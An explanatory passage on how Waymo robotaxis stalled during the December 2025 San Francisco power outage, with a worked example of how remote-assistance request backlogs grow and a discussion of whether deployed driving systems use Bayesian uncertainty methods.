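A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 disabled traffic lights and mobile networks, as Axios reported in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Fortune (2025) described robotaxis stopping in the middle of intersections while other cars swerved around them. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask staff for confirmation. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and delayed some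 responses (quoted by Stanford CIS, an internet-law centre at Stanford University).

Such a backlog can build up quickly. Twenty staff who each need 30 seconds per request can together answer 40 a minute. If an outage raises requests from 10 to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, and after ten minutes a car has to wait five minutes for an answer. A shift often affects many cars at once, so a company can't plan its staffing as if the cars' requests were independent. In the thyroid study, a move to new images similarly doubled the radiologist's share of cases.

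*Waymos blocked roads and caused chaos during San Francisco power outage*, in the San Mateo Daily Journal, reports that Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the disruption an "operational management failure" and not an apparent software failure. Better uncertainty estimates could still have helped if they had reduced unnecessary requests. In January 2026, Smart Cities Dive reported that Waymo was updating its whole fleet to give the cars more information about regional power cuts. That makes the situation more familiar to the driving system, so the cars should need to make fewer requests.

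There seems to be no public evidence that Waymo's requests for help rely on a Bayesian method, or that any deployed driving system uses a Bayesian neural network or a deep ensemble to detect unfamiliar conditions. Waymo (2025) lists twelve criteria for deciding when a car is safe to deploy and acknowledges that each new area brings new uncertainty and risk. An overview of Waymo's AI (Waymo, 2025) describes a simulator for testing the driving system and a "critic" that evaluates it. These safeguards are compatible with both Bayesian and non-Bayesian ways of estimating uncertainty. There also seems to be no public evidence that safety regulators require Bayesian methods for this purpose.

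Companies take part in the research. Yandex collected the Shifts traffic scenes, and Mercedes-Benz employees co-wrote both *Forecasting the Past* and *Shift & Drift*. But Filos and colleagues tested their ensembles in a simulator and on recorded traffic, and Malinin and colleagues used only recordings, so neither group had an ensemble control a car on a public road.
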